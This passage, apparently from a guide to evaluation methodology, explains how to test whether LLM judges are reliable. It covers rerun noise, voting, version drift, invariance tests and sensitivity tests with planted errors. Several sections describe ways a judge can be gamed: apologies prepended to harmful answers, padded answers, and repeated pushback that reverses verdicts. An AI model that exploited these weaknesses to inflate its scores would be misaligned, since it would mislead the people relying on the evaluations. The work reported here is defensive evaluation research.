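It is clearer that the judges differ than by how much. Ayyagari did not switch off caching, so the true disagreement may be higher, and cached replies may explain some of Haiku's high consistency. All four judges also ran on one company's cloud platform. Gemini used the smallest reasoning budget available, and a larger one could have made it either more or less stable.

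### Fifty trials on close pairs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used far fewer items and many more repeats. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, one side averaged 9.3 out of 10 and the other 9.4. The judges ran at temperature 1, the default.

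The mean flip rate, here the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, was 13.6%. Comparing it with Ayyagari's figures requires converting it to test-retest disagreement, and the result depends on how the flips are spread across items. If each item's verdicts fell into only two categories, Yagubyan's results would imply disagreement of 14% to 21%.

Few pairs had flip rates close to the mean. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20% for each judge. The highest flip rate was 56%, which is possible only because a tie counts as a third verdict. Coding, writing and reasoning questions tended to be less stable than factual ones, though each category had too few questions to establish the pattern.

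Yagubyan then estimated how many trials it takes to find the majority verdict by drawing smaller samples from the 50 trials. A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Averaged over all the pairs, about three trials were enough to match it 90% of the time and eleven were enough for 95%. For the 15 least stable pairs, 15 trials matched it 90% of the time, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. A team that runs eleven trials on every pair will therefore waste most of them on easy pairs and still get some of the hard ones wrong.

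These figures do not apply directly to other judges. Both models are older and come from one company, and temperature 1 adds randomness that many teams avoid. At temperature 0, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the flips may reflect a preference for one position. A strict test-retest study would keep the order fixed and test the effect of order separately.

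Verdicts can be much more stable when a task has clearer criteria. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four judges checked 320 texts against yes/no questions, such as whether a performance review had a constructive tone or stayed within 200 words. Each judge graded each text 90 times at temperature zero, and its verdicts agreed with one another more than 99% of the time on average.

The judges' reasons were less stable than their verdicts. When they checked the 200-word limit, the most common word count they gave for a text appeared in only about 19% of the runs. A judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next and pass the text both times. Both verdicts could be right, but miscounting could lead to wrong verdicts on texts near the limit. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code. Saving the judge's full text makes these errors visible, whereas someone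 who saw only the verdicts would think the judge was almost perfect.

### Majority voting by one judge

A team can make an unstable judge steadier by asking it several times and taking the most common verdict. Suppose the judge gives its usual verdict on an item 80% of the time, and each run is independent. With three votes, the usual verdict wins if it appears three times or exactly twice:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

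With five votes, it wins if it appears at least three times, which happens 94% of the time. Voting helps less on the items where repeated runs disagree most, as the bottom row of this table shows.

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not it is correct. If a judge passes a dangerous answer 80% of the time, a single run has a 20% chance of catching the danger, and a majority vote over five runs has a 6% chance.

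Voting can still raise accuracy over a whole benchmark, up to a limit. Suppose the judge's usual verdict is correct on 85% of items, and the judge gives that verdict 80% of the time on every item. One run will be correct on 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71% of items. Five votes raise this to 81%, but no number of votes can raise it above 85%.

In practice, a judge may already be close to its accuracy limit with one vote. Yang and colleagues, who ran the debate experiment with the missing records, also tested repeated votes by Qwen3 1.7B, a small model. It picked the better of two answers on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Its errors were highly correlated between runs (at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical), so extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

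Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar limit in essay marking and wrote that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Nine of twelve judges met a common standard of self-consistency (a coefficient of 0.80) with one scoring, and the other three met it with two. But even when Sunkavalli averaged three scores from each judge, the best judge agreed more closely with trained human markers than the markers agreed with each other on only one of four sets of English essays.

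A benchmark that uses majority voting also needs its own reliability test. If the published score is based on five votes per item, each repeat needs five new votes per item. Test-retest results from single votes would make the benchmark look less stable than it is.

Voting on every item multiplies the cost, and much of the money goes to items on which the judge gives the same verdict every time. Yagubyan suggests a first pass of five to ten trials, then 20 to 50 on items that look borderline. The team should write the rule for extra votes into the test plan, so that nobody can keep adding votes until a favoured model wins.

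### Changes in the judge over months

Rerunning an evaluation within one afternoon cannot detect the unannounced updates mentioned earlier. Companies also retire models. Sunkavalli's provider withdrew one judge after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform.

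Sunkavalli also measured how much scores move between versions. The judges marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. All five version changes shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. The other shifts were +125, −71 and −19. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see a 133-point decline even if the students wrote equally well.

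The usual safeguard is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that the judge regrades at regular intervals. Because the answers never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge or the software around it. If the tested model's scores fall while the anchor scores stay the same, the judge is probably not responsible. Old scores are enough to detect a change, but grades from human experts also show whether the judge now agrees with them more or less than before.

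The size of the anchor set depends on the smallest shift the team wants to catch. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the 5% significance level:

number of anchors = (2.8 × standard deviation of the score changes / smallest shift that matters)²

The standard deviation here measures how much the score changes vary from answer to answer when the same judge or a new version regrades them. If it is 50 points and the team wants to detect a 20-point shift, the team needs (2.8 × 50 / 20)² = 49 anchors. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift required about 100.

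For pass/fail verdicts, the team can compare how many changed in each direction. Suppose the verdicts on 14 of the hospital's 200 anchors change, 12 from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass. If the judge had not changed, both directions should be equally common, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The earlier split of nine and eight is typical of random variation.

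Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common monitoring method that runs a new significance test at the 5% level each time another anchor score arrives. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. A team that checks monthly for a year can avoid most of these false alarms by dividing the 5% among the twelve checks.

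Li's own method lets a team check continuously whether the judge has changed. It works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. The program starts with a stake of 1 and raises an alarm when the stake passes a set limit. If the judge is unchanged, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty, however often the team checks. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test.

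### Overlap runs when a judge is replaced

When a team deliberately replaces its judge, it should have both judges grade the same stored answers before retiring the old one. The old judge should grade them twice, because the differences between its two sets of grades show how much of its disagreement with the new judge is ordinary noise.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) show why comparing average scores is not enough. They had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 also had a higher average than version 3.1, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few might not have noticed a problem. Of the proposals in the top 30% under the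 old version, 59% dropped out of the top 30% under the new one.

Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 judge calls before the switch, with a different response to each kind of problem.

| Result of the overlap run | Response |
|---|---|
| The new judge gives almost every answer the same score | Do not use it in this form |
| The answers change order by more than the old judge's own noise | Regrade the earlier answers with the new judge |
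| Only the average score moves | Convert between the two scales |

Conversion takes little work, but it can't correct a change in how essays are ranked. Sunkavalli tested it by using 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average. The correction removed almost all of the false 133-point decline, but across all the judges, the typical error on individual essays fell only from 191 points to 160. A converted score may be accurate enough to track a group's average but not to decide whether one student passes.

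The answers in the overlap run should resemble the ones the judge will grade in use. On a specially built set of clean and deliberately flawed proposals, Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations. On ordinary proposals the difference was only 0.11, and the uncertainty interval included zero. A team that used the special set to convert its scores would have overcorrected.

An overlap run is possible only while both judges are available, so the team should do it as soon as it chooses a successor. A team that keeps its own copy of an open-weight judge can do it at any time. If a hosted judge becomes unavailable before the overlap run, the new judge can still regrade every earlier model's stored answers, which puts old and new models on one scale again. A team that kept only aggregate scores would have to start over.

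## Changing things that should not alter the score

An invariance test changes something that should not affect the score and checks whether the score stays the same. If the hospital's judge passes advice written as a bulleted list but fails the same advice written as a paragraph, its verdict depends on the layout as well as the medical content. Rerunning the judge on the same answer cannot reveal this, because the layout is the same in every run.

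Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, express the requirement as an equation. If a change keeps an answer's facts and logic intact, an unbiased judge satisfies:

average score of the changed answer = average score of the original answer

Each average is over repeated gradings. The equation should hold for every answer, because a change that raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount leaves the aggregate score the same, even though the irrelevant change affected every score.

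### Building an invariance test

The tester starts by listing features that can vary without affecting quality.

| Feature | Change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of two answers | Show the second answer first | Both texts |
| Layout | Turn headings and bullet points into paragraphs | The content |
| Length | Add transitional phrases | The facts and advice |
| Tone | Add a few neutral, scholarly words | The facts and advice |
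| Attribution | Put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before the answer | The whole answer |
| Judge's instructions | Add typos or line breaks | The criteria |

Each test version should change only one feature. If a rewrite is both longer and more formal, a higher score could come from either.

Some of these changes, such as swapping the order of two answers or adding an attribution, are harmless because they leave the answers themselves unchanged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, used an even safer change, adding 64 random characters to the judge's instructions with a label telling the judge to ignore them.

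Rewriting an answer is riskier because it can change the answer's quality. A language model told to lengthen an answer might add a useful warning, and a judge would then be right to raise the score. People who do not know which version is the original should therefore compare the quality of a sample of pairs. Xu and colleagues ran a human check of this kind on their length and tone rewrites, and the rated quality stayed about the same.

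The human check can also show whether a feature is irrelevant. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had judges compare the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. Readers might find Markdown clearer, in which case a preference for it would not be a bias. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could be off by more than ten points, so the bias is clear for the judge at 97% but less certain for the one at 73%.

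Finally, the test needs an unchanged repeat for comparison. In *Jagged Judges*, the random characters changed 6.8% of verdicts on average across nine judges, but repeating the original instructions changed 4.9%, so most of those changes would have happened without the random characters.

Suppose the hospital turns the lists in its 200 stored answers into paragraphs and has the judge grade them again. The verdict changes on 29 answers, or 14.5%, compared with 8.5% in the unchanged rerun. The team should also check the direction of the changes. If 22 answers went from pass to fail and only seven went the other way, the aggregate score fell by 7.5 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time.

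### Eight sets of instructions for one judge

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) made this comparison for the judge's instructions. Yorke used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard, with stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and o3-mini (the baseline). A fixed version of GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders at temperature zero, on a scale from −2 (baseline much better) to +2 (candidate much better). Yorke averaged the two scores and counted a positive average as a win for the candidate, a negative average as a win for the baseline, and zero as a tie.

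Yorke varied three things, with two options for each, which gave eight setups:

- **Criteria.** Arena-Hard's own criteria, such as helpfulness, relevance and concision, or criteria that put accuracy first.
- **Output.** Reasoning followed by a verdict, or the verdict label alone.
- **Framing.** No description of the task, or a sentence saying that it comes from coding assistance.

The default setup used Arena-Hard's criteria, reasoning and no description. Yorke ran it three times and every other setup twice, all on one day.

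The three default runs gave aggregate scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale where 50 means the models are level. But on average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs, more than twice the highest rate in Ayyagari's reruns of four judges. Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal scores, so many prompts were close calls, and each outcome depended on two verdicts instead of one. Writing out the reasoning may matter even more, since the setups that returned only a label changed just 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes on a rerun.

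### Separating the effect of a change from rerun noise

When Yorke compared the label-only setup with the default, 41.6% of outcomes differed. Some of those would have differed even between two runs of the same setup, so Yorke subtracted an allowance for noise in three steps.

1. Compare every run of the new setup with every run of the default, and average the share of outcomes that differ.
2. Average the two setups' own test-retest disagreement.
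3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

excess = disagreement between setups − (default's test-retest disagreement + new setup's test-retest disagreement) / 2

For the label-only setup, this is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) / 2 = 28.2 percentage points. For the accuracy-first setup, it is 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2, or about 6.7 points.

| Change from the default | Outcomes that differ | New setup's own disagreement | Excess | Change in aggregate score |
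|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points | +0.47 |
| Accuracy first | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points | −0.49 |
| Label only | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points | −4.09 |

The choice of which disagreement to subtract matters when one setup is much noisier than the other. The label-only setup would have an excess of 20.5 points after subtracting only the default setup's disagreement, and 36.0 points after subtracting only the label-only setup's own disagreement.

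A little algebra shows what the excess measures. Suppose the runs are independent, and a prompt has some chance of a win, a tie and a loss under each setup. The expected excess for that prompt is:

excess = ½ × (difference in win chance² + difference in tie chance² + difference in loss chance²)

The excess is therefore zero only if all three chances are the same under both setups. Suppose the default gives a win 80% of the time and a tie otherwise, while the new setup always gives a win. Both usually give a win, but the excess is ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04, or 4 points. Yorke acknowledges this and counts a gain in consistency as part of the effect of changing the instructions.

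Squaring also makes small shifts hard to see. If a new setup raises the chance of a win from 50% to 60% on every prompt, at the expense of ties, the excess is only 1 point, even though ten more prompts in every hundred are now wins. A tester should therefore report the excess together with the change in the aggregate score, which is better for detecting many small shifts in one direction.

### Why the aggregate score can hide changed verdicts

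Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline. As in the hospital's rerun, most of these changes cancelled out. The accuracy-first criteria also changed outcomes in both directions, so the aggregate fell by only half a point, well within its margin of error.

The label-only setup moved the aggregate by about four points, but that figure shows little of how the verdicts changed. The judge switched from one winner to the other on only 4.0% of prompts, while 31.4% became ties. A developer who discards ties before training a model on the verdicts would lose a large part of the data.

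Outcomes changed most often on close calls. When the default judge had scored a prompt as an exact tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) kept the same outcome through all 17 runs.

How much this matters depends on the decision. The default and accuracy-first setups give almost the same result when comparing these two models, but using one instead of the other would often change which individual answers go to a safety reviewer. The effect on a larger ranking falls somewhere in between. The three unchanged default runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because several models had scores close to its own.

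Yorke's percentages would probably be lower for models further apart in ability. The study covers only one pair of models and one main judge. It has no human grades, so it cannot show which setup was more accurate.

### When a change of instructions is not irrelevant

The accuracy-first setup may not belong in an invariance test. Under its instructions, the judge must rank a correct but less helpful answer above a more helpful but less correct one. Arena-Hard's original criteria have no such rule, and they also include creativity and concision. A judge that follows instructions should therefore reach different verdicts on some prompts, which may account for part of the 6.7-point excess.

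For one of Yorke's prompts, the verdict should change between the default judge and the accuracy-first judge. The prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both answers. The candidate's program failed all three examples and the baseline's passed them all. In an earlier run, the default judge had declared the candidate the clear winner, while the accuracy-first judge had preferred the baseline.

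The label-only setup raises a similar problem. It drops the explanation as well as the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes. The 28.2 points reflect all of these changes combined, and Yorke does not attribute them to the missing explanation alone.

The coding description comes closest to an irrelevant change, at least on the coding prompts, where it gives the judge only obvious information. The excess there was 2.2 points, which is not clearly different from zero. On the mathematics prompts, where the description was false, the excess was 5.5 points.

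Yorke's results are still useful for the accuracy-first criteria, but they measure how much the verdicts depend on a choice that sensible testers might make differently, which is a separate question. If two reasonable sets of criteria produce different winners, the benchmark's report should give both results and the criteria used.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested changes that were much closer to irrelevant. They made three altered copies of each judge's instructions, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks and one with five synonyms swapped in. They regard restructured instructions as a new instrument that needs its own test.

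Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of an answer from the behaviour of the judge:

chance of a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − β)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, and β is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more. α measures how sharply the judge separates answers on either side of that point. An answer's θ is the same under all four versions of the instructions, but each version has its own α and its own β for every score. The model estimates all of these values from the judge's scores.

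The researchers then calculate marginal reliability and prompt consistency. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates, and they require at least 0.70. Prompt consistency is based on the idea that answers with the same score should be of similar quality. It measures how much the spread of quality within each score varies across the four versions, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The researchers accept values up to 0.10.

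None of the seven judges met both limits on every criterion. When grading summaries, GPT-4o met both for relevance, consistency and fluency, but not for coherence. GPT-4o mini's prompt-consistency figure for fluency was 0.60, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o. Judges of computer-generated images had high marginal reliability (0.80 to 0.96) but were very sensitive to wording, with prompt-consistency figures from 0.16 to 1.32.

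More detailed instructions often helped. The figure for GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue sounded fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step. But step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's figure from 0.21 to 0.47, so a team should test any such fix on its own judge.

Prompt consistency misses changes that shift every score equally. If a typo made the judge add one point to every score, the same answers would still be grouped together, and the figure would be zero, a perfect result. A model could then clear a pass mark because of the typo. The method also compares the original instructions only with altered copies, not with a second run of the original, so ordinary noise can make a judge look sensitive to wording. Rerunning the original instructions and comparing average scores would fix both problems.

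Researchers also disagree about synonyms. *Jagged Judges* avoided paraphrases because, when a judge enforces a written policy, a small change of wording can change what counts as a violation. The same is true of the hospital's rubric, where replacing "advises against ibuprofen" with "discourages ibuprofen" could legitimately turn a fail into a pass. Typos and line breaks are safer changes for a rubric like this.

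### Answer order in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of answer order, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026. The test used three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences, JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

Two judges, Qwen 3 8B (figures given earlier) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a position bias above 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125, which means one position won about 62.5% of the time instead of half. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family, had a bias of only 0.002.

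The researchers also counted how often a verdict changed when they swapped the order of the answers. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of items and GPT-5.4 mini on 13.7%. The self-consistency figures that Norman and colleagues report imply that two runs with the order unchanged would disagree on about 1% of items for Qwen and about 11% for GPT-5.4 mini. Nearly all of Qwen's changes therefore come from the order, while most of GPT-5.4 mini's look like ordinary variation between runs. The position-bias figures, 0.192 for Qwen and 0.013 for GPT-5.4 mini, support this.

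A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed on 7.7% of MT-Bench items and 25.3% of JudgeBench items, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 3.8% on MT-Bench to 2.2% on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and switched off or restricted most judges' built-in reasoning, so the same models may behave differently in other setups.

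The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. This cancels a consistent preference for one position, but it doubles the number of judgments and turns some order-dependent verdicts into ties. A benchmark should at least randomize the order. RewardBench's standard loading code always put the better answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 100%. Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions before testing.

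### Checking the "kappa deflation" figure

Norman and colleagues also report that the judges' agreement with people is much lower after correcting for chance. On MT-Bench, percentage agreement exceeded Cohen's kappa by 34 to 41 points, a gap they call "kappa deflation". They conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

The formula for kappa gives a different result. People's verdicts on MT-Bench can be a win for either answer or a tie, and the researchers put chance agreement at about one third. With 85% agreement, kappa should be:

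(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

The discrepancy arises because the two measures cover different items. Norman and colleagues leave out every item that people called a tie when they calculate percentage agreement, but they include those items in kappa. Working backwards, a kappa of 0.48 with chance agreement of one third implies that the judge agreed with people on only about 65% of all items:

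0.33 + 0.48 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.65

About 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 come from including ties again, and about 17 come from correcting for chance.

RewardBench offers a check because its labels contain no ties. With two equally likely answers, chance agreement is 0.50, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement with the labels should give a kappa of 0.91. The reported value is 0.90, and the average gap over all the judges is only about 10 points.

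The researchers are still right that 85% overstates how well these judges match people on MT-Bench. But much of the problem is that the judges often name a winner where people see a tie. A team told only that its agreement was "inflated by chance" might not think to examine how its judge handles ties. Percentage agreement and kappa should always cover the same items.

### Apologies that make an answer look safe

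Safe answers tend to share a style, which creates a weakness specific to safety judges. A model that refuses a dangerous request often apologizes, so a judge could learn to look for the apology and ignore what follows it. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on answers to requests involving misinformation, self-harm and other dangers. They added a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer without changing the rest, including any harmful content.

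In the first test, each judge compared an answer with an apologetic copy of it, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, and eight other judges favoured it by 39 to 83 points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and only Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

In the second test, which was closer to real use, each judge compared answers from two different models before and after the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. The apology raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by 10 to 13 points with four other judges. Repeating the GPT-4 Turbo test without changes moved win rates by only 0.5 points, so noise cannot explain the shift. A developer could therefore raise a model's score more by adding apologies than by making the model safer.

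High agreement with human raters did not ensure that a judge would ignore apologies, so a check against human grades cannot replace an invariance test. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement of the 11 judges, 71%, but favoured the apologetic copies by 66 points. Command R Plus, which resisted the apology, tied for the lowest agreement, 62%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that a judge that only detects apologies can agree with humans if most of the safe answers in the human-graded set contain one.

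Fake citations had a smaller, usually negative effect. A closing offer of further help made almost no difference in the second test. The researchers also took the majority verdict of three judges with opposing biases, which reduced the effect of the apology but did not remove it. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current models, but the test is easy to repeat.

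### Challenging a verdict without new evidence

If a judge can hold a conversation, testers can also question its verdict. *Jagged Judges* tested nine judges on 14 grading tasks, such as spotting harmful replies or AI-written text, and then challenged their verdicts in several ways. The mildest challenge was a fixed message of doubt. Stronger ones offered a counterargument, appealed to an expert or claimed that three reviewers disagreed. In the strongest, another model argued with the judge for up to ten turns.

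Only the message of doubt is clearly an invariance test, because it contains no argument or claim. The judges reversed 14.0% of their two-way verdicts (safe or unsafe, for example) after one such message, and 26.7% after ten. About 5.5% changed when the input was repeated unchanged. On a five-point scale, only 0.5% of ratings shifted by two points or more after one message, but 12.3% did after ten.

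The other challenges are harder to interpret because a good counterargument should change a judge's verdict, and even a report that three reviewers disagree would be relevant if it were true. The researchers therefore checked the reversals against known labels. Between 56% and 63% of the reversals under the scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those made when a model argued back.

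These percentages show that pushback made the judges less accurate overall, but not that it was more likely to reverse a correct verdict than an incorrect one. If a judge is right 70% of the time and reverses two-way verdicts at random, 70% of its changes will also be from right to wrong, because 70% of its verdicts were correct to begin with.

A judge's consistency on repeats was a poor predictor of its consistency under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its judgments least often across repeats, random characters and swapped arguments, at 2% of the time on average, but it changed them 44% of the time under sustained pressure. The nine judges were most likely to change their judgments on items they had disagreed about from the start.

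The researchers chose mostly borderline items, which raised the reversal rates. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, repeated doubt reversed 19.6% of two-way verdicts, compared with 28.0% on the harder selection. They also did not test people, who may well change their minds too. These results matter little for a benchmark that ends the conversation after one verdict, but much more where whoever wrote the answer, or a program acting for them, can appeal.

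### Older biases that now measure small

Early studies of LLM judges warned most often about biases toward long answers and toward answers in a particular position. Some recent studies find both biases to be small, but the results depend heavily on the test.

Norman and colleagues found practically no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict for any of the 21 judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword answers at greater length without adding information, and no judge's win rates changed by more than 2.5 points.

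Soumik got quite different results with padded answers about 2.8 times as long as the originals. Scores range from −1, if the judge always chose the shorter answer, to +1, if it always chose the longer.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
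| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The same models appear in both columns, so newer judges cannot fully explain the difference. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length. If the longer answers are slightly worse, their lower quality can offset a judge's preference for length and leave no correlation. The answers in each of Soumik's pairs had the same content, so little besides length could influence the choice. The low correlations suggest that length did not distort the verdicts on MT-Bench much, but they do not rule out that a developer could gain by padding a model's answers.

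Position bias similarly depends on the test. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges, but the two answers in each pair were identical, and a judge can easily recognize identical texts as a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4o showed no position bias between near-identical answers, but swapping the order of answers from two different models shifted the win rates it assigned by 15 points. The best pairs for an order test therefore differ in wording but are close in quality.

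Layout has received less attention than either, but it had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. The preference for Markdown over plain prose ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a benchmark isn't meant to measure layout, converting every answer to the same format before the judge reads it can avoid much of this problem.

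## Changing things that should alter the score

An LLM judge that passes every answer measures nothing, yet it gets a perfect result on every repeat and invariance test. Its verdicts stay the same when a team reruns it, changes the layout of the answers or rewords the instructions. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a thermometer fixed at one reading.

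In a sensitivity test, the tester makes a change that should move the score, such as adding a dangerous error to a good answer, and checks whether the score moves. A judge's sensitivity here is the share of such changes that move its verdict in the right direction.

In medical diagnosis, sensitivity instead means the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. By that definition, a judge that rejects every answer has a sensitivity of 100%, even though planting an error never changes its verdict. AI researchers also write of "prompt sensitivity", usually meaning an unwanted response to the wording of the instructions, which invariance tests check for. The word is ambiguous in laboratories too. Westgard's *Detection Limit Experiment for Method Validation* lists "sensitivity" among six terms that manufacturers use for the smallest amount a test can detect, and advises readers to find out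 which experiment produced the figure.

### Telling four judges apart

Suppose four judges each grade 100 good answers, all written as bulleted lists. A team reruns the judges on the same answers, then on the answers rewritten as paragraphs, and finally on the original lists with a serious error added to each. The table shows how many verdicts change each time.

| Judge | Rerun | Lists turned into paragraphs | Serious error planted |
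|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (passes everything) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic (tosses a coin) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Biased (passes only bulleted lists) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Good | 3 | 4 | 90 |

Without the last column, the constant judge looks slightly better than the good one. The erratic judge changes its score for half the planted errors, but it does so just as often when nothing has changed. A detection rate therefore means little unless the team also tests harmless edits to the same answers.

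Some real judges come close to always giving the same verdict. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, changed under 1% of its verdicts on a rerun and was right about 90% of the time, but it caught only about 10% of the planted errors. A judge that passed nearly everything would get similar figures if most of the original answers were correct.

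Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, combines the two kinds of test in one figure:

paired discrimination = share of faulty versions flagged − share of correct versions flagged

The study used records of AI agents that looked up test results and ordered drugs in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri planted one clinical error in each of 416 copies of correct records, and six judges graded the originals and the copies separately. When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records, and their discrimination was about zero. When they saw the full record, their discrimination rose to 0.75. gpt-oss 120B caught the most faulty records, 96% compared with 85% for Gemma 3 27B, but Gemma raised fewer false alarms and had higher discrimination, 0.81 compared with 0.77.

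### Planting errors and checking them

The hospital's team could test its judge's sensitivity in six steps.

1. Choose some replies that pharmacists consider good and some that they consider bad.
2. Plant one error in a copy of each good reply, and make further copies with larger or smaller errors.
3. Repair the fault in a copy of each bad reply. A judge that is merely severe will catch the planted errors but also fail the repaired replies.
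4. Make a harmless edit to another copy of each reply.
5. Have people who do not know which version is which confirm that each edit had the intended effect.
6. Have the judge grade every version in a fresh conversation, and compare the verdicts with those on the originals.

As with invariance tests, people should check any edits that a language model writes. Chen and colleagues at first kept an edit only if a model judged that it made a claim stronger. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim sound more certain. Each time, it identified the change but judged that it didn't matter. A test built this way would contain only errors that a model can already detect, so it would overstate how well every judge detects errors.

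Detection rates also depend on which model writes the errors. Hassell and colleagues tested the same judges on edits written by two models. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 48.6% of the errors written by Qwen 3.8 Max and 67.6% of those written by Kimi K3. A report should therefore describe the planted errors and name the model that wrote them.

The errors should include omissions, which judges often find harder to detect. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges caught most of the false findings that researchers had added to X-ray and scan reports, but undercounted missing findings whenever a report lacked more than one.

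A judge can't catch an error without seeing the evidence. An agent can skip a required blood test without changing its final answer, so a judge that reads only the answer can't detect the omission. In Ghafouri's study, showing judges the hospital system's responses as well as the agent's actions raised discrimination by 0.39. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge checked claims better on all eleven benchmarks in a fact-checking collection when it could read the source document.

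### The smallest error a judge reliably catches

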